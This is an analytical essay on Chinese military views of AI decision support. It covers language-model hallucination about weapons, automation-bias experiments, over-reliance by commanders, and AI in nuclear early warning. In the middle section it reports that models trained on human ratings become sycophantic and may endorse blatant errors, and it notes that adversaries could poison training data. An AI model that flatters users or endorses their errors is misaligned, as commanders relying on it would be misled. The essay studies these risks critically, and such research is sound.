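When asked to explain its conclusion, a language model generates more text, which may not match how it reached that conclusion. Its explanation therefore may not resolve the complaint about black boxes. Nobody can train a language model on reports from a war that China did not fight, either.

Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the AVIC Chengdu institute that designed the J-20 stealth fighter, warned in June 2026 that language models can make up facts about weapons. His article appeared in a journal run by the state arms maker Norinco. According to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026), Zhang thinks the models are good at searching large amounts of data and analysing weapons, but warns that they can invent an aircraft's speed, payload or combat radius and give the wrong frequency bands for a radar. An engineer who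 relied on the wrong bands might shape an aircraft to evade frequencies the radar doesn't use.

Zhang's concerns go beyond aircraft design. Sözcü's *Savaşları bir anda tersine çevirecek hata tespit edildi*, a Turkish newspaper report on the same article, adds that models might invent bases, units and troop movements, or plan a mission that exceeds an aircraft's range. If staff fed the invented units into a simulation, its estimate of the enemy's strength would be wrong. MiGFlug thinks Zhang's paper reads as if its author has tried the tools. This is plausible but only a guess, and MiGFlug reports no error rate.

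Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang (2026) argue in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值*, a civilian paper on communication, that technical means can hardly eliminate hallucination, because opacity, probability and autonomy are essential features of large models. They think people should tolerate hallucination more in some uses than in others. An intelligence analyst asking about a radar needs a correct answer, while a slogan writer can enjoy a surprising one.

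A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it typically uses probability to pick each next word from a range of likely ones. Yu and colleagues discuss the temperature setting, which adjusts the balance between accuracy and creativity. If an officer asks twice for the range of an enemy missile and gets 300 kilometres, then 450, he can at least tell that something is wrong. At a very low temperature, he might get 450 both times, in the same assured tone, even though the true figure is 300.

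Sycophancy can change the answer too. The PLA Daily article blamed it on training methods and human feedback, Liu reported. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. So a model may argue persuasively for the northern route when a commander asks why it is best, but against it when asked about its dangers. The article warned that a model might even endorse blatant errors. Recorded Future (2025), a report by an American security company, argues that PLA intelligence could also become less objective if analysts use models built to conform with Party ideology.

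The best-known case of such an error is American. CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces in the Middle East had prepared that spring to board a Chinese vessel because an intelligence report wrongly claimed that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) recounts that an analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest, and then used AI to write up the result. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that the danger arises when speed takes priority over verification. Feng's newspaper, the state-run Global Times, has an interest in publicising an American blunder, but a PLA analyst could make the same mistake with a similar tool.

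Chinese tests of language models in command roles have been more encouraging, though not very convincing. In a December 2023 paper, Sun Yifeng's team at a PLA university described a simulation of the 2011 American intervention in Libya. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* (2024) reported that a military AI gave Baidu's chatbot Ernie both sides' weapons and deployments and that, after several rounds of dialogue, Ernie correctly predicted the next American move. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) disputes that reading of the paper and denies that any experiment on Ernie took place.

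Even if the experiment took place as reported, it shows very little about prediction. The Libya campaign was more than twelve years old, and Ernie had very likely been trained on news reports and histories of it, so the model could have "predicted" events by reproducing those accounts. A fair test would use an exercise or crisis from after the model's training ended and compare its forecasts with those of officers who had the same information.

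Other tests measure narrower abilities. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues describe a military language model from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They use a case study in command to support their claim that it handles military terms and several types of input well. But a model can understand an order perfectly and still recommend a bad plan. Chen reported that, in tests, a Chinese language model that directs electronic-warfare drones made better air-combat decisions than experienced human experts. Jamming a radar has clear goals and quick feedback, though, so success at it is weak evidence that the same kind of model could judge an enemy's intentions.

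### Would the new fixes work?

Zhang's first proposal is to restrict models to trusted military data and give them searchable knowledge bases that people can use to check facts. This should work well for questions such as a radar's frequency, if the knowledge base is right. But it can't be used to predict whether a fleet will attack tomorrow, because no database contains the answer.

The proposal also conflicts with China's own security rules. China's defence system keeps classified work physically separate from the public internet, so developers of sensitive weapons largely can't use current language models, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's digest of a May 2026 news report. The PLA would have to build its own secure systems. Some researchers are trying to do this on a small scale through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Aaj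 TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, says that military-linked researchers want to transfer reasoning from Western models into small ones they can run locally. An analyst quoted there thinks reasoning is much harder to transfer than correct answers. If so, models secure enough for classified data may also be weaker.

Zhang also recommends clearer prompts and a cross-check in which different AI systems check each other's answers for mistakes. A cross-check is more useful when the systems differ more. If two models are each wrong on 5 per cent of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one question in 400. If both learned from the same Western model or the same faulty website, both could be wrong on as many as one in 20, and their agreement would make the error look more credible.

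Physics offers a stronger check for some tasks. Zhang found that AI output can contradict basic physical laws, according to RBC-Ukraine's (2026) report on his article. Engineers can build known equations into a model's training, and The Star's *‘New form of war’* (2026) describes Chinese researchers who use such "physics-informed" networks to simulate how radio waves cross from air into seawater. The method suits radio waves because their equations are known, but no such equations exist for an admiral's plans.

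Human analysts could catch many of the remaining errors. But Zhang warns that as AI produces more information and recommendations, verifying each one in detail becomes harder.

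## Why would commanders accept wrong advice?

Officers often have understandable reasons for accepting wrong advice from a machine. They may have no time to check it, or the machine may have been right every other day that year. Chinese authors write mainly about short deadlines and excess information, while most of the evidence for other causes comes from experiments and accidents outside China. The most relevant experiment is fairly reassuring, but its subjects were American cadets, and several features of the PLA could make its officers either more or less trusting of AI.

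### Too little time, too much to read

Chinese authors name time pressure more clearly than any other cause. Qi Haotian fears that commanders will be led by the machine's tempo. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts of nuclear command worry that leaders will miscalculate because AI leaves them less time to decide. But faster decisions are also an argument for adopting AI. In a June 2022 PLA Daily article, Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Qian urged the PLA to bring AI into command more quickly, and Yuan cites the article for a list of benefits that includes shorter decision times.

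A short deadline can make an officer act on advice he doesn't fully believe. Even if the staff officer in the standoff at sea doubts the 87 per cent estimate, when his six minutes are up he must either send it on or hold it back on a hunch.

Excess information has a similar effect. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* explains that commanders are interested in AI because they must combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. As the amount of information grows, the software becomes more useful, but people can check less of its work.

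Staff cuts may make commanders more likely to accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data and helps to identify targets. With twenty people, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But a larger staff would have included people who knew which radar tended to show ships that weren't there.

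A 2024 PLA news article warned of "information cocoons," a worse version of the problem because a filter can win an officer's trust while hiding information from him. Suppose the software picks 40 reports out of 4,000, and the officer checks all 40 and finds no mistakes. He then trusts the system more, even though the report that would have changed his mind is among the 3,960 he never saw.

### A good record and a precise number

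People are often slow to trust a machine, but once they believe it works, they may stop questioning it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites flight-simulator experiments in which people who had very good but imperfect automation made more mistakes than people without it. They missed problems the system did not flag, and they tended to follow its directions even when their training suggested the aircraft was at risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

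In peacetime, a system can build up an excellent record without being good at the task that matters. Software that had predicted "no major attack on China today" every morning since 1979 would have been right every time, even if it had no ability to detect an attack. An officer who had worked with it for ten years might well believe it over a lookout. Chinese engineers complain that peacetime tests are a poor guide to wartime performance, but the evidence on how a good record affects users comes from Western sources.

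Precise outputs can also give false comfort. Suppose the software got its 87 per cent by finding fifteen past exercises that resembled the present standoff, thirteen of which ended in an attack. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 62 to 96 per cent, even if exercises were a perfect guide to war. An officer would probably question the estimate if it were shown as "thirteen out of fifteen exercises", but might assume that somebody had already checked it if it were shown as "87%".

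The wording on a screen can have the same effect. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike" when its satellite had only detected a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display that showed the flash would reduce automation bias, because the operator would know what the sensor had measured. They admit that the operator would then have to interpret the flash himself. A force that bought the software to save time may not want its operators to take time doing this.

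Language models can give officers persuasive arguments as well as numbers, so the sycophancy that PLA Daily described causes both over-reliance and errors.

### Lost skills and shared blame

Officers who let software do a task for years may lose the ability to do it themselves. Horowitz and colleagues warn that people may be unable to take control from a machine if their skills have withered or if they don't understand how it works. They give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing everyone on board. The crew had manual control but did not understand how the aircraft's automated systems would respond.

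Advisory software may erode staff officers' ability to recognize faulty reports. An officer who pieces together an enemy fleet's position from raw reports learns what a faulty one looks like. If software does this work for five years, his successor may never learn this, and will have no estimate of his own to compare with the software's. He might not notice the loss, because the software will usually be right. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports research suggesting that the language-model tools the Pentagon is rushing to deploy can undermine human thought and communication. That research is general and does not show that any armed force has lost skill in this way.

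An officer may also follow advice because it protects him. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* describes a British comedy character who types in each customer's request and announces "Computer says no". Deferring to the program frees her from any responsibility for the customer. A staff officer has more to lose than she does. If he accepts wrong advice, the log shows that he followed procedure, whereas wrongly overriding the software leaves a record that he ignored a warning and lost a ship.

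So a commander may follow advice he thinks is probably mistaken. This is over-reliance without automation bias, and teaching him how neural networks fail would do little to prevent it. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A recommendation can change which choice feels like inaction. An officer would normally see starting a war as the action, but once software has recommended a strike, he may feel that stopping it is the action.

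Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects armed forces to deal with this much as they deal with ships that run aground, by making rules that hold commanders and operators responsible. Clear rules would help. But if inquiries punish officers for overriding the AI and forgive them for following it, officers will soon learn to follow it despite those rules.

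The idea that officers might welcome a machine to blame comes mainly from Western work. Among Chinese authors, the philosophers Wang and Liu come closest to it with their "tracing" condition for human control.

### AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel's war in Gaza shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. The Israeli military used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

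If the experts are right, the important decision is how much confidence to require, which the commander makes before any analyst looks at a name. Suppose he accepts any identification with 90 per cent confidence, and the software produces 1,000 names at exactly that level. Even if the software's confidence is perfectly accurate, about 100 will be wrong. The analyst who approves one of the 100 can say he followed the rules, the commander that he never saw the name, and the engineer that the software worked as described.

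US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

According to Yuan, Chinese analysts seem to have concluded from such uses of AI that AI target selection has made strikes much faster and more precise, but that it also raises serious ethical and legal questions, including over strikes that kill civilians in violation of humanitarian law. One of his sources, Zhang Weihua's article in the *Chinese Review of International Law*, came out in 2025, so it can't be a response to the targeting of Iran in the 2026 war.

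Yuan points to the killing of much of Iran's top leadership in the first hours of the war and concludes that forces with more advanced AI have clear advantages. This may be true, but the number of targets hit doesn't show how often officers approved bad recommendations. PLA officers following these wars from a distance see successful strikes on television within hours, but may wait years for an inquiry into a mistaken one to become public. They could therefore come to trust the technology more than its users do.

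After the American plan to board a Chinese ship, Shen Yi warned about putting speed before verification. His warning is more directly relevant to over-reliance than these comments on law and military advantage.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 from Chinese cities. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

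In most rounds, an adviser then offered a second opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to defer to it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. Participants were also about three percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds. This fits the worry about time pressure, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so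 the deadline may not have been the cause.

Switching is a rough measure of over-reliance because it includes both people who correct a mistake and people who abandon a right answer, so the curve shows only indirectly who accepts wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn also pool the nine countries, adjusting for differences between them, and do not report a separate result for the 1,000 Chinese participants. A separate analysis of those responses could still give a first answer.

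In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. The table gives the results from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
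| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI (second row), the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They found AI more exciting than the public did, but they also worried more about its dangers and were less inclined to think it was more accurate than humans.

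Kahn and colleagues read the last row as evidence that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The 44.4 per cent figure for rejecting good advice is probably too high to support this. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in total, and they counted 516. The figure therefore seems to include many cadets whose first answer was already right. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because a person who changes a right answer to a wrong one has clearly been misled.

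The cadets were also more likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was said to have been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Trusting such a label is sensible when the testers are honest and the battle resembles the test. It would have misled the cadets if the supplier had tested the system only on clear photographs taken in good weather.

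The experiment leaves out several causes of over-reliance. Cadets earned a small course credit for finishing, whatever their score, so their careers were not at stake. They used the adviser for only a few minutes, which is too short to lose a skill or become complacent after a long run of success. The experiment could not test whether they would miss a danger that the AI did not mention. The two groups also took the test in different years, 2022 and 2025, and chatbots became common in between.

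Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which implies that they know of no similar published test of PLA officers. They also found that future officers can be harder to mislead than civilians of the same age, so concerns about commanders should not rest on surveys of the public.

### Would PLA officers be different?

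The PLA's own view of its officers gives some reason for concern. Its "five incapables" fault officers for being unable to judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops and deal with the unexpected. A decision support system is meant to help with at least three of these. An officer who has heard for years that he can't judge a situation may be relieved to have a machine do it.

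Horowitz and Kahn found something similar among civilians. Participants who had got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. This may have been rational, because people who are bad at a task have more to gain from help. Likewise, if PLA officers judge situations as badly as the slogan suggests, some of their deference to a good system would be justified. They would be over-relying on it only where it was no better than they were.

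Combat experience does not always make people more skeptical of machines, so the PLA's lack of it is a weaker explanation for over-reliance than it seems. A veteran may sense that something is wrong with a predicted attack, and the PLA has very few veterans of a major war. But combat can also teach crews to trust a system too much. After Patriot's success in the Gulf War, American investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among its crews. The crew of the USS Vincennes was in the middle of a fight when it mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner.

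Centralised command could make it harder for officers to reject an AI system's advice. If a higher headquarters issues the software and approves its settings, an officer who overrides it may seem to be questioning his superiors. PLA commanders also share authority with political commissars, and Party committees take major decisions collectively. A committee has more people who might spot an error, but it would struggle to meet if a decision were needed within six minutes.

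Horowitz and colleagues make the best-known argument that Chinese doctrine encourages over-reliance. They note that Chinese officials publicly present AI-supported decision-making as a potentially decisive innovation, and that Chinese military theory stresses information dominance (a decisive advantage in gathering and using information) and victory through scientific planning. Officers who believe that the side with the best calculations wins may find it hard to reject an AI system's advice.

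Horowitz and colleagues give a Soviet example of how this could happen. During the Cold War, the KGB built a computer model called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and work out when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send it information that fitted what Soviet leaders already believed, so its results confirmed the leaders' fears. Many of these leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to believe its numbers.

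The argument about China is much thinner than the one about the Soviet Union. It consists of two sentences, each citing a report from the American think tank where Scharre worked, and it infers how officials will behave from what they and their theorists write. Horowitz and colleagues say only that these ideas "may" make officials susceptible. The West Point results also give some reason to doubt the argument, because they suggest that enthusiasm at the top of an army need not make its junior officers gullible. The US Army is enthusiastic about AI too, and West Point made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the academic year, yet its cadets were harder to mislead than civilians.

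One could also argue that the Party values control too much to trust a machine. It has spent decades making sure that the army obeys it, and it has no obvious reason to let an algorithm make decisions that it would hardly leave to a general. PLA Daily's position that AI should enhance human agency without replacing it is consistent with this view, as is the low trust in AI that Yuan found among Chinese writers on nuclear command.

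The Party's reluctance to share power is a good argument against autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against software that gives advice. A leader who accepts a machine's estimate keeps all his formal authority, so a Party that guards its power could still be careless about where its information comes from. The Soviet Communist Party was also reluctant to share power, yet its VRYAN computer model still reinforced its fears of an American attack.

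Distrust of people can make machines more attractive. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a nuclear-armed government that feared a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could keep control. Xi has removed most members of his own Central Military Commission and might prefer a computer's estimate to that of a general he expects to purge, though nobody outside his circle can know this. The Party's caution probably makes China less likely to let a machine make the final decision, but does little to stop a hurried officer or a suspicious leader from believing the machine's output.

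### When checking makes things worse

Human checking is worthwhile only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Kahn gives the example of the US Navy, which tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot must stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

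The same thing could happen in a command post. Suppose, for example, that an AI is right 90 per cent of the time. An officer checks all its advice, corrects half of its errors, and overrides 10 per cent of its correct advice. Now suppose that enemy deception cuts the AI's accuracy to 50 per cent, while the officer keeps checking as before.

| Out of 1,000 assessments | Normal conditions | Under deception |
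|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 500 |
| Errors the officer corrects | 50 | 250 |
| Correct advice he overrides | 90 | 50 |
| Right after his checks | 860 | 700 |

Compared with accepting all the AI's advice, the officer's checks lower the share of correct decisions from 90 to 86 per cent in normal conditions but raise it from 50 to 70 per cent under deception. With these habits, he does more good than harm whenever the AI's accuracy is below about 83 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is optimistic, since decoys that fool the software may fool him too. If he caught only a fifth of the AI's errors under deception, the figure would be 55 per cent.

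This is why a model's accuracy is a poor guide on its own. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should focus less on how reliable a model is and more on how well it fits the thinking of the team that uses it. In the example, the same officer and software work badly together on a quiet day but fairly well under attack.

Calibrated trust would mean accepting the advice in normal conditions and checking it under deception. If the enemy used deception on one day in ten, an officer who did this would be right 88 per cent of the time. One who accepted everything would be right 86 per cent of the time, and one who checked everything about 84 per cent. But the officer has to recognise when the enemy is using deception, and a competent enemy will try to make those days look normal.

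The figures also give all errors equal weight, although a mistake on a quiet day may send a patrol to the wrong place and a mistake under deception may start a war or lose a fleet. A commander might therefore prefer the officer who checks everything, despite his lower score. Peacetime inspectors would probably prefer the officer who accepts everything, because in normal conditions he gets four more assessments in every hundred right. An army that promoted staff officers on their peacetime accuracy would therefore teach them to stop checking.

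## What could over-reliance do in nuclear decisions?

Over-reliance on AI could lead a government to fire nuclear weapons in response to an attack that isn't happening. Chinese specialists mostly expect nuclear-armed states to use AI to detect missiles, identify them and suggest responses. They worry that a mistake or an enemy trick at any of these stages will mislead the person who gives the order. The harm a false warning could do depends largely on whether China waits for the first warhead to land before it responds. China is building sensors that would let it respond sooner, and its fear of American AI gives it a reason to use them.

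### From the sensor to the launch crew

A nuclear decision runs through six steps: sensing, warning, assessment, options, order and execution.

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects that rise above the horizon. AI could combine their data and pick out a missile that a tired operator would miss. Zhang Dongdong, an academic at Dalian Maritime University, argued in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning and detection more reliable, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

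Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, is more pessimistic. In an April 2025 article, he argued that AI in NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation in several ways. Yuan draws on this article to warn that opponents or third parties could contaminate training data. A third party might do this to make two nuclear powers fight. Yuan adds that an enemy may hide its mobile missile launchers or change their design. Software that has learned to recognise launchers by their eight axles might miss a redesigned one, or mistake an eight-axle lorry for a launcher on its way to fire.

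Warning means deciding which signals deserve a senior officer's attention. Richter's Jamestown Foundation article describes Chinese experts who hope AI will screen incoming information and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time to respond. Authors from NUDT, the PLA university, feared in 2021 that leaders would have less time, because AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems very quickly. The country attacked would struggle to detect the attack, issue a warning or work out who was responsible, and might feel pressure to use its weapons while it still could. The NUDT authors thought this pressure would be worst for a country that launches on warning.

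Paralysis could remove the other sources that an officer would use to check an AI system's output, though it isn't itself over-reliance, since nobody can rely on a system that has stopped working. If hackers shut down three radars and leave the fourth running, the staff will probably believe what the fourth shows.

At the assessment step, analysts judge whether the warning is real, who is attacking and what the attacker wants. In their 2018 report for Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng were most hopeful about AI at this step. They argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed countries distrust each other and have to guess at intentions. For example, if radar indicates an American attack but new satellite images show American bombers parked without fuel, an analyst has good reason to doubt the radar.

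The deepfakes of senior leaders that the NUDT authors worried about could do particular harm at this step, because they can seem to confirm another error. A false radar track might not convince anyone by itself, but it would be more convincing if an intelligence service had just obtained a fake video of the American president ordering a strike.

Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article also raises a concern about how each side will interpret the other. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Yuan cites that article and Horowitz (2026) for the argument that neither side can see how the other's AI reaches its decisions, so neither can predict what the other will do. Some of that argument may come from Horowitz, who is American.

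Some Chinese scholars foresee AI that generates possible responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque recommendations from such software can bias a decision-maker towards acting. This may be partly because of how staff phrase their requests. If they ask for ways to respond to a missile attack, the software will probably list strikes and may omit the option of waiting.

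Xi and Biden agreed that people should still give the order to use nuclear weapons, but AI may change what leaders think they can gain. In *智能武器*, a Chinese article on intelligent weapons, Huang Zhong (2020) predicted that a state ahead in AI would be more willing to use or threaten to use strategic nuclear weapons, and that a state losing an intelligentized war might turn to tactical ones. A leader could make either choice because they trusted a computer's forecast of the war too much.

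Execution covers the links that carry the order, the crews who launch, and the missiles themselves. Zhang Dongdong hoped AI would improve NC3 and autonomous nuclear delivery platforms. Yuan lists the inherent risks of autonomous weapons among Chinese worries. Trust matters less at this stage because a missile's guidance computer works whether or not anyone trusts it, but it is also too late to correct an earlier mistake.

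The same experts often express both hopes and fears about AI, although foreign surveys can make this look like a debate between optimists and pessimists. Saalman presents Zhang Dongdong's article as an example of optimism, then cites it again for fears about weaker deterrence, escalation and nuclear misuse. Chen and Zhu also wrote at length about how AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers. These hopes and fears are compatible, because a more accurate warning system can still be more dangerous if its users stop checking it.

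### A person gives the order

Suppose an aide tells the leader in Beijing that 40 missiles will land in 18 minutes, that confidence is 99 per cent, and that the staff has three plans for retaliation. Software detected and counted the missiles, calculated the confidence and drafted the plans. The leader can refuse all three plans and use his own judgement on whether China should retaliate, but he can hardly judge for himself whether the attack is real.

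The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the danger of over-reliance as false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' awareness of a situation. Richter points out that a state could even use AI for autonomous targeting while keeping people in the decision.

Having more people check a warning may not catch an error. Suppose a radar officer, a theatre command post and a duty general in Beijing each confirm the attack. If all three looked at the same picture, assembled by the same software, the leader may mistake one piece of evidence for three. To avoid this, at least one of them would need a source that bypasses the software, such as the raw radar returns. Yuan's list of factors that could influence nuclear use includes whether AI becomes a single point of failure.

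American policy is at least meant to cover the earlier steps. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that a human would remain in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. "Informing" should include warning and assessment, though how much of that work is covered depends on which actions count as critical. In the same testimony, he said his command would use AI to speed up human decisions.

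Yuan cites nuclear risks from Yang Zhirui's 2024 article and from one by Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance. Most of these risks could arise even when a person gives every order. They include errors that nobody can predict or explain, rushed miscalculations and reliance on compromised AI analysis.

Lu also worries about too little trust. According to Saalman, Lu argues that opaque nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system's output in an emergency. A leader who does not understand why the software raises alarms might ignore a real one.

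### Why most alarms would be false

Most alarms from even a very accurate warning system would be false, because nuclear attacks are so rare. In an example with invented figures, a system screens 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as space launches, missile tests and odd reflections of sunlight. It catches 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of other events, or about ten false alarms a year.

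| Period | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year with one attack | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| A century with one attack | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A crisis week with a 10% chance of attack | 0.099 | 0.19 | 34% |
| The same week with three times as many ambiguous events | 0.099 | 0.58 | 15% |

An officer who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may think an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real. If attacks come once a century, the chance that an alarm is real is about 0.1 per cent. The 99 per cent is the chance of an alarm when there is an attack, but the officer needs to know the chance of an attack when there is an alarm.

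Leaders would be right to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, when it is more credible. But a crisis probably also produces more ambiguous events, because both sides move launchers, jam radars and fly closer to each other. In the last row of the table, more than five in six alarms are still false.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it also detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Over the century, the two sensors would together confirm about one real attack and one false alarm, so a confirmed alarm would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. If a shared cause, such as a glint of sunlight, led the second sensor to confirm a tenth of the first's false alarms, about 100 would be confirmed, and a confirmed alarm would be real about 1 per cent of the time.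 Using one AI model to interpret both sensors' data matters so much because the model could make the same mistake with both.

Engineers could cut the system's false alarms from ten a year to one every ten years. Over a century with one attack, about 9 per cent of alarms would then be real, up from about 0.1 per cent. But most officers on a five-year posting would never see a false alarm, so they would not have learned from experience to check whether an alarm was real.

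The European Leadership Network published a similar fictional scenario, set in 2029 during a war over Taiwan. An American warning model, trained on artificially generated data, has a perfect record of detecting test launches. It reports a barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines, and its operator has little time to verify the warning. The model's detection record doesn't measure how often it reports launches that didn't happen.

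Nobody could be sure of the 99 per cent figure either. One Chinese observer whom Richter cites thinks good training data is especially scarce in the nuclear field. China can measure peacetime false alarms well because it has years of harmless events to test a system on. But it can only estimate how well the system would detect a real attack, using simulations and test launches. The number of false alarms in a war is probably the hardest to know.

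### What China has built

China publishes general principles about its nuclear forces but few details of how it commands them. Saalman relies largely on a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. According to that report, the CMC's orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go directly to the launch units. They would skip the joint command that runs conventional campaigns, which would save time. The main command centre is in Beijing, and lower command posts are underground, on the road or in the air.

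The same report describes a growing network of sensors, including early-warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars to detect stealthy aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Saalman calls some of this development "alleged". Joint theatre command posts would collect, analyse and pass on the information. If this is right, news of an attack would go through more stages than the order to respond, and software could shape it at each one.

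Saalman finds more evidence of AI in work related to this system than in the system itself. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. In 2015 a state missile maker began work on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. In 2020 the PLA reportedly ordered an AI "early warning platform", but it warns of cyberattacks. Much of the rest of Saalman's survey describes possible uses of AI in bombers and missiles rather than known ones.

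None of this shows that China already uses AI to help decide whether it is under nuclear attack. Yuan writes that nuclear command systems increasingly rely on deep learning and on expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning), but gives no Chinese example. SIPRI (2024) lists unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack and a lack of good data among the factors that could slow nuclear forces' adoption of AI. Chinese authors distrust AI for much the same reasons, so the PLA may have held back because of them.

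### Launch or wait

China has promised since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats the promise and says that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires. The paper also describes efforts to build "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" capabilities. It does not say whether a rapid response would come before or after enemy warheads land.

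In December 2024 the US Department of Defense assessed that China was building space and ground sensors that would give it the option of launching on warning. This is better evidence of what China will be able to do than of what it has decided, because early warning would be useful even to a government that did not plan to launch on warning. Such a government could use the time to move its leaders to shelter and send its mobile launchers out of their garrisons.

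The alternative to launching on warning is riding out an attack, which means absorbing the first strike and retaliating with whatever survives. Waiting is a very good way to test whether the warning was true. If missiles are expected within 30 minutes and none have landed after 40, leaders can conclude that the alarm was false, and no one has died. If warheads do land, leaders can take hours or days to work out who fired them. China's underground and mobile command posts would help them do this.

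Launching on warning removes that test. A state can combine it with a no-first-use policy, because it would still intend to fire only after an enemy had fired. But if China's sensors falsely reported an attack, it would use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating.

Chinese authors disagree about whether AI would give leaders more time or less, and both sides could be right. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites detect a launch after two minutes, that China needs eight minutes to launch its missiles after an order, and that staff need twelve minutes to assess a warning without AI and two minutes with it.

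| | Attack arrives in 30 minutes | Attack arrives in 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Last chance to order a launch | Minute 22 | Minute 6 |
| Assessment ready without AI | Minute 14 | Minute 14 |
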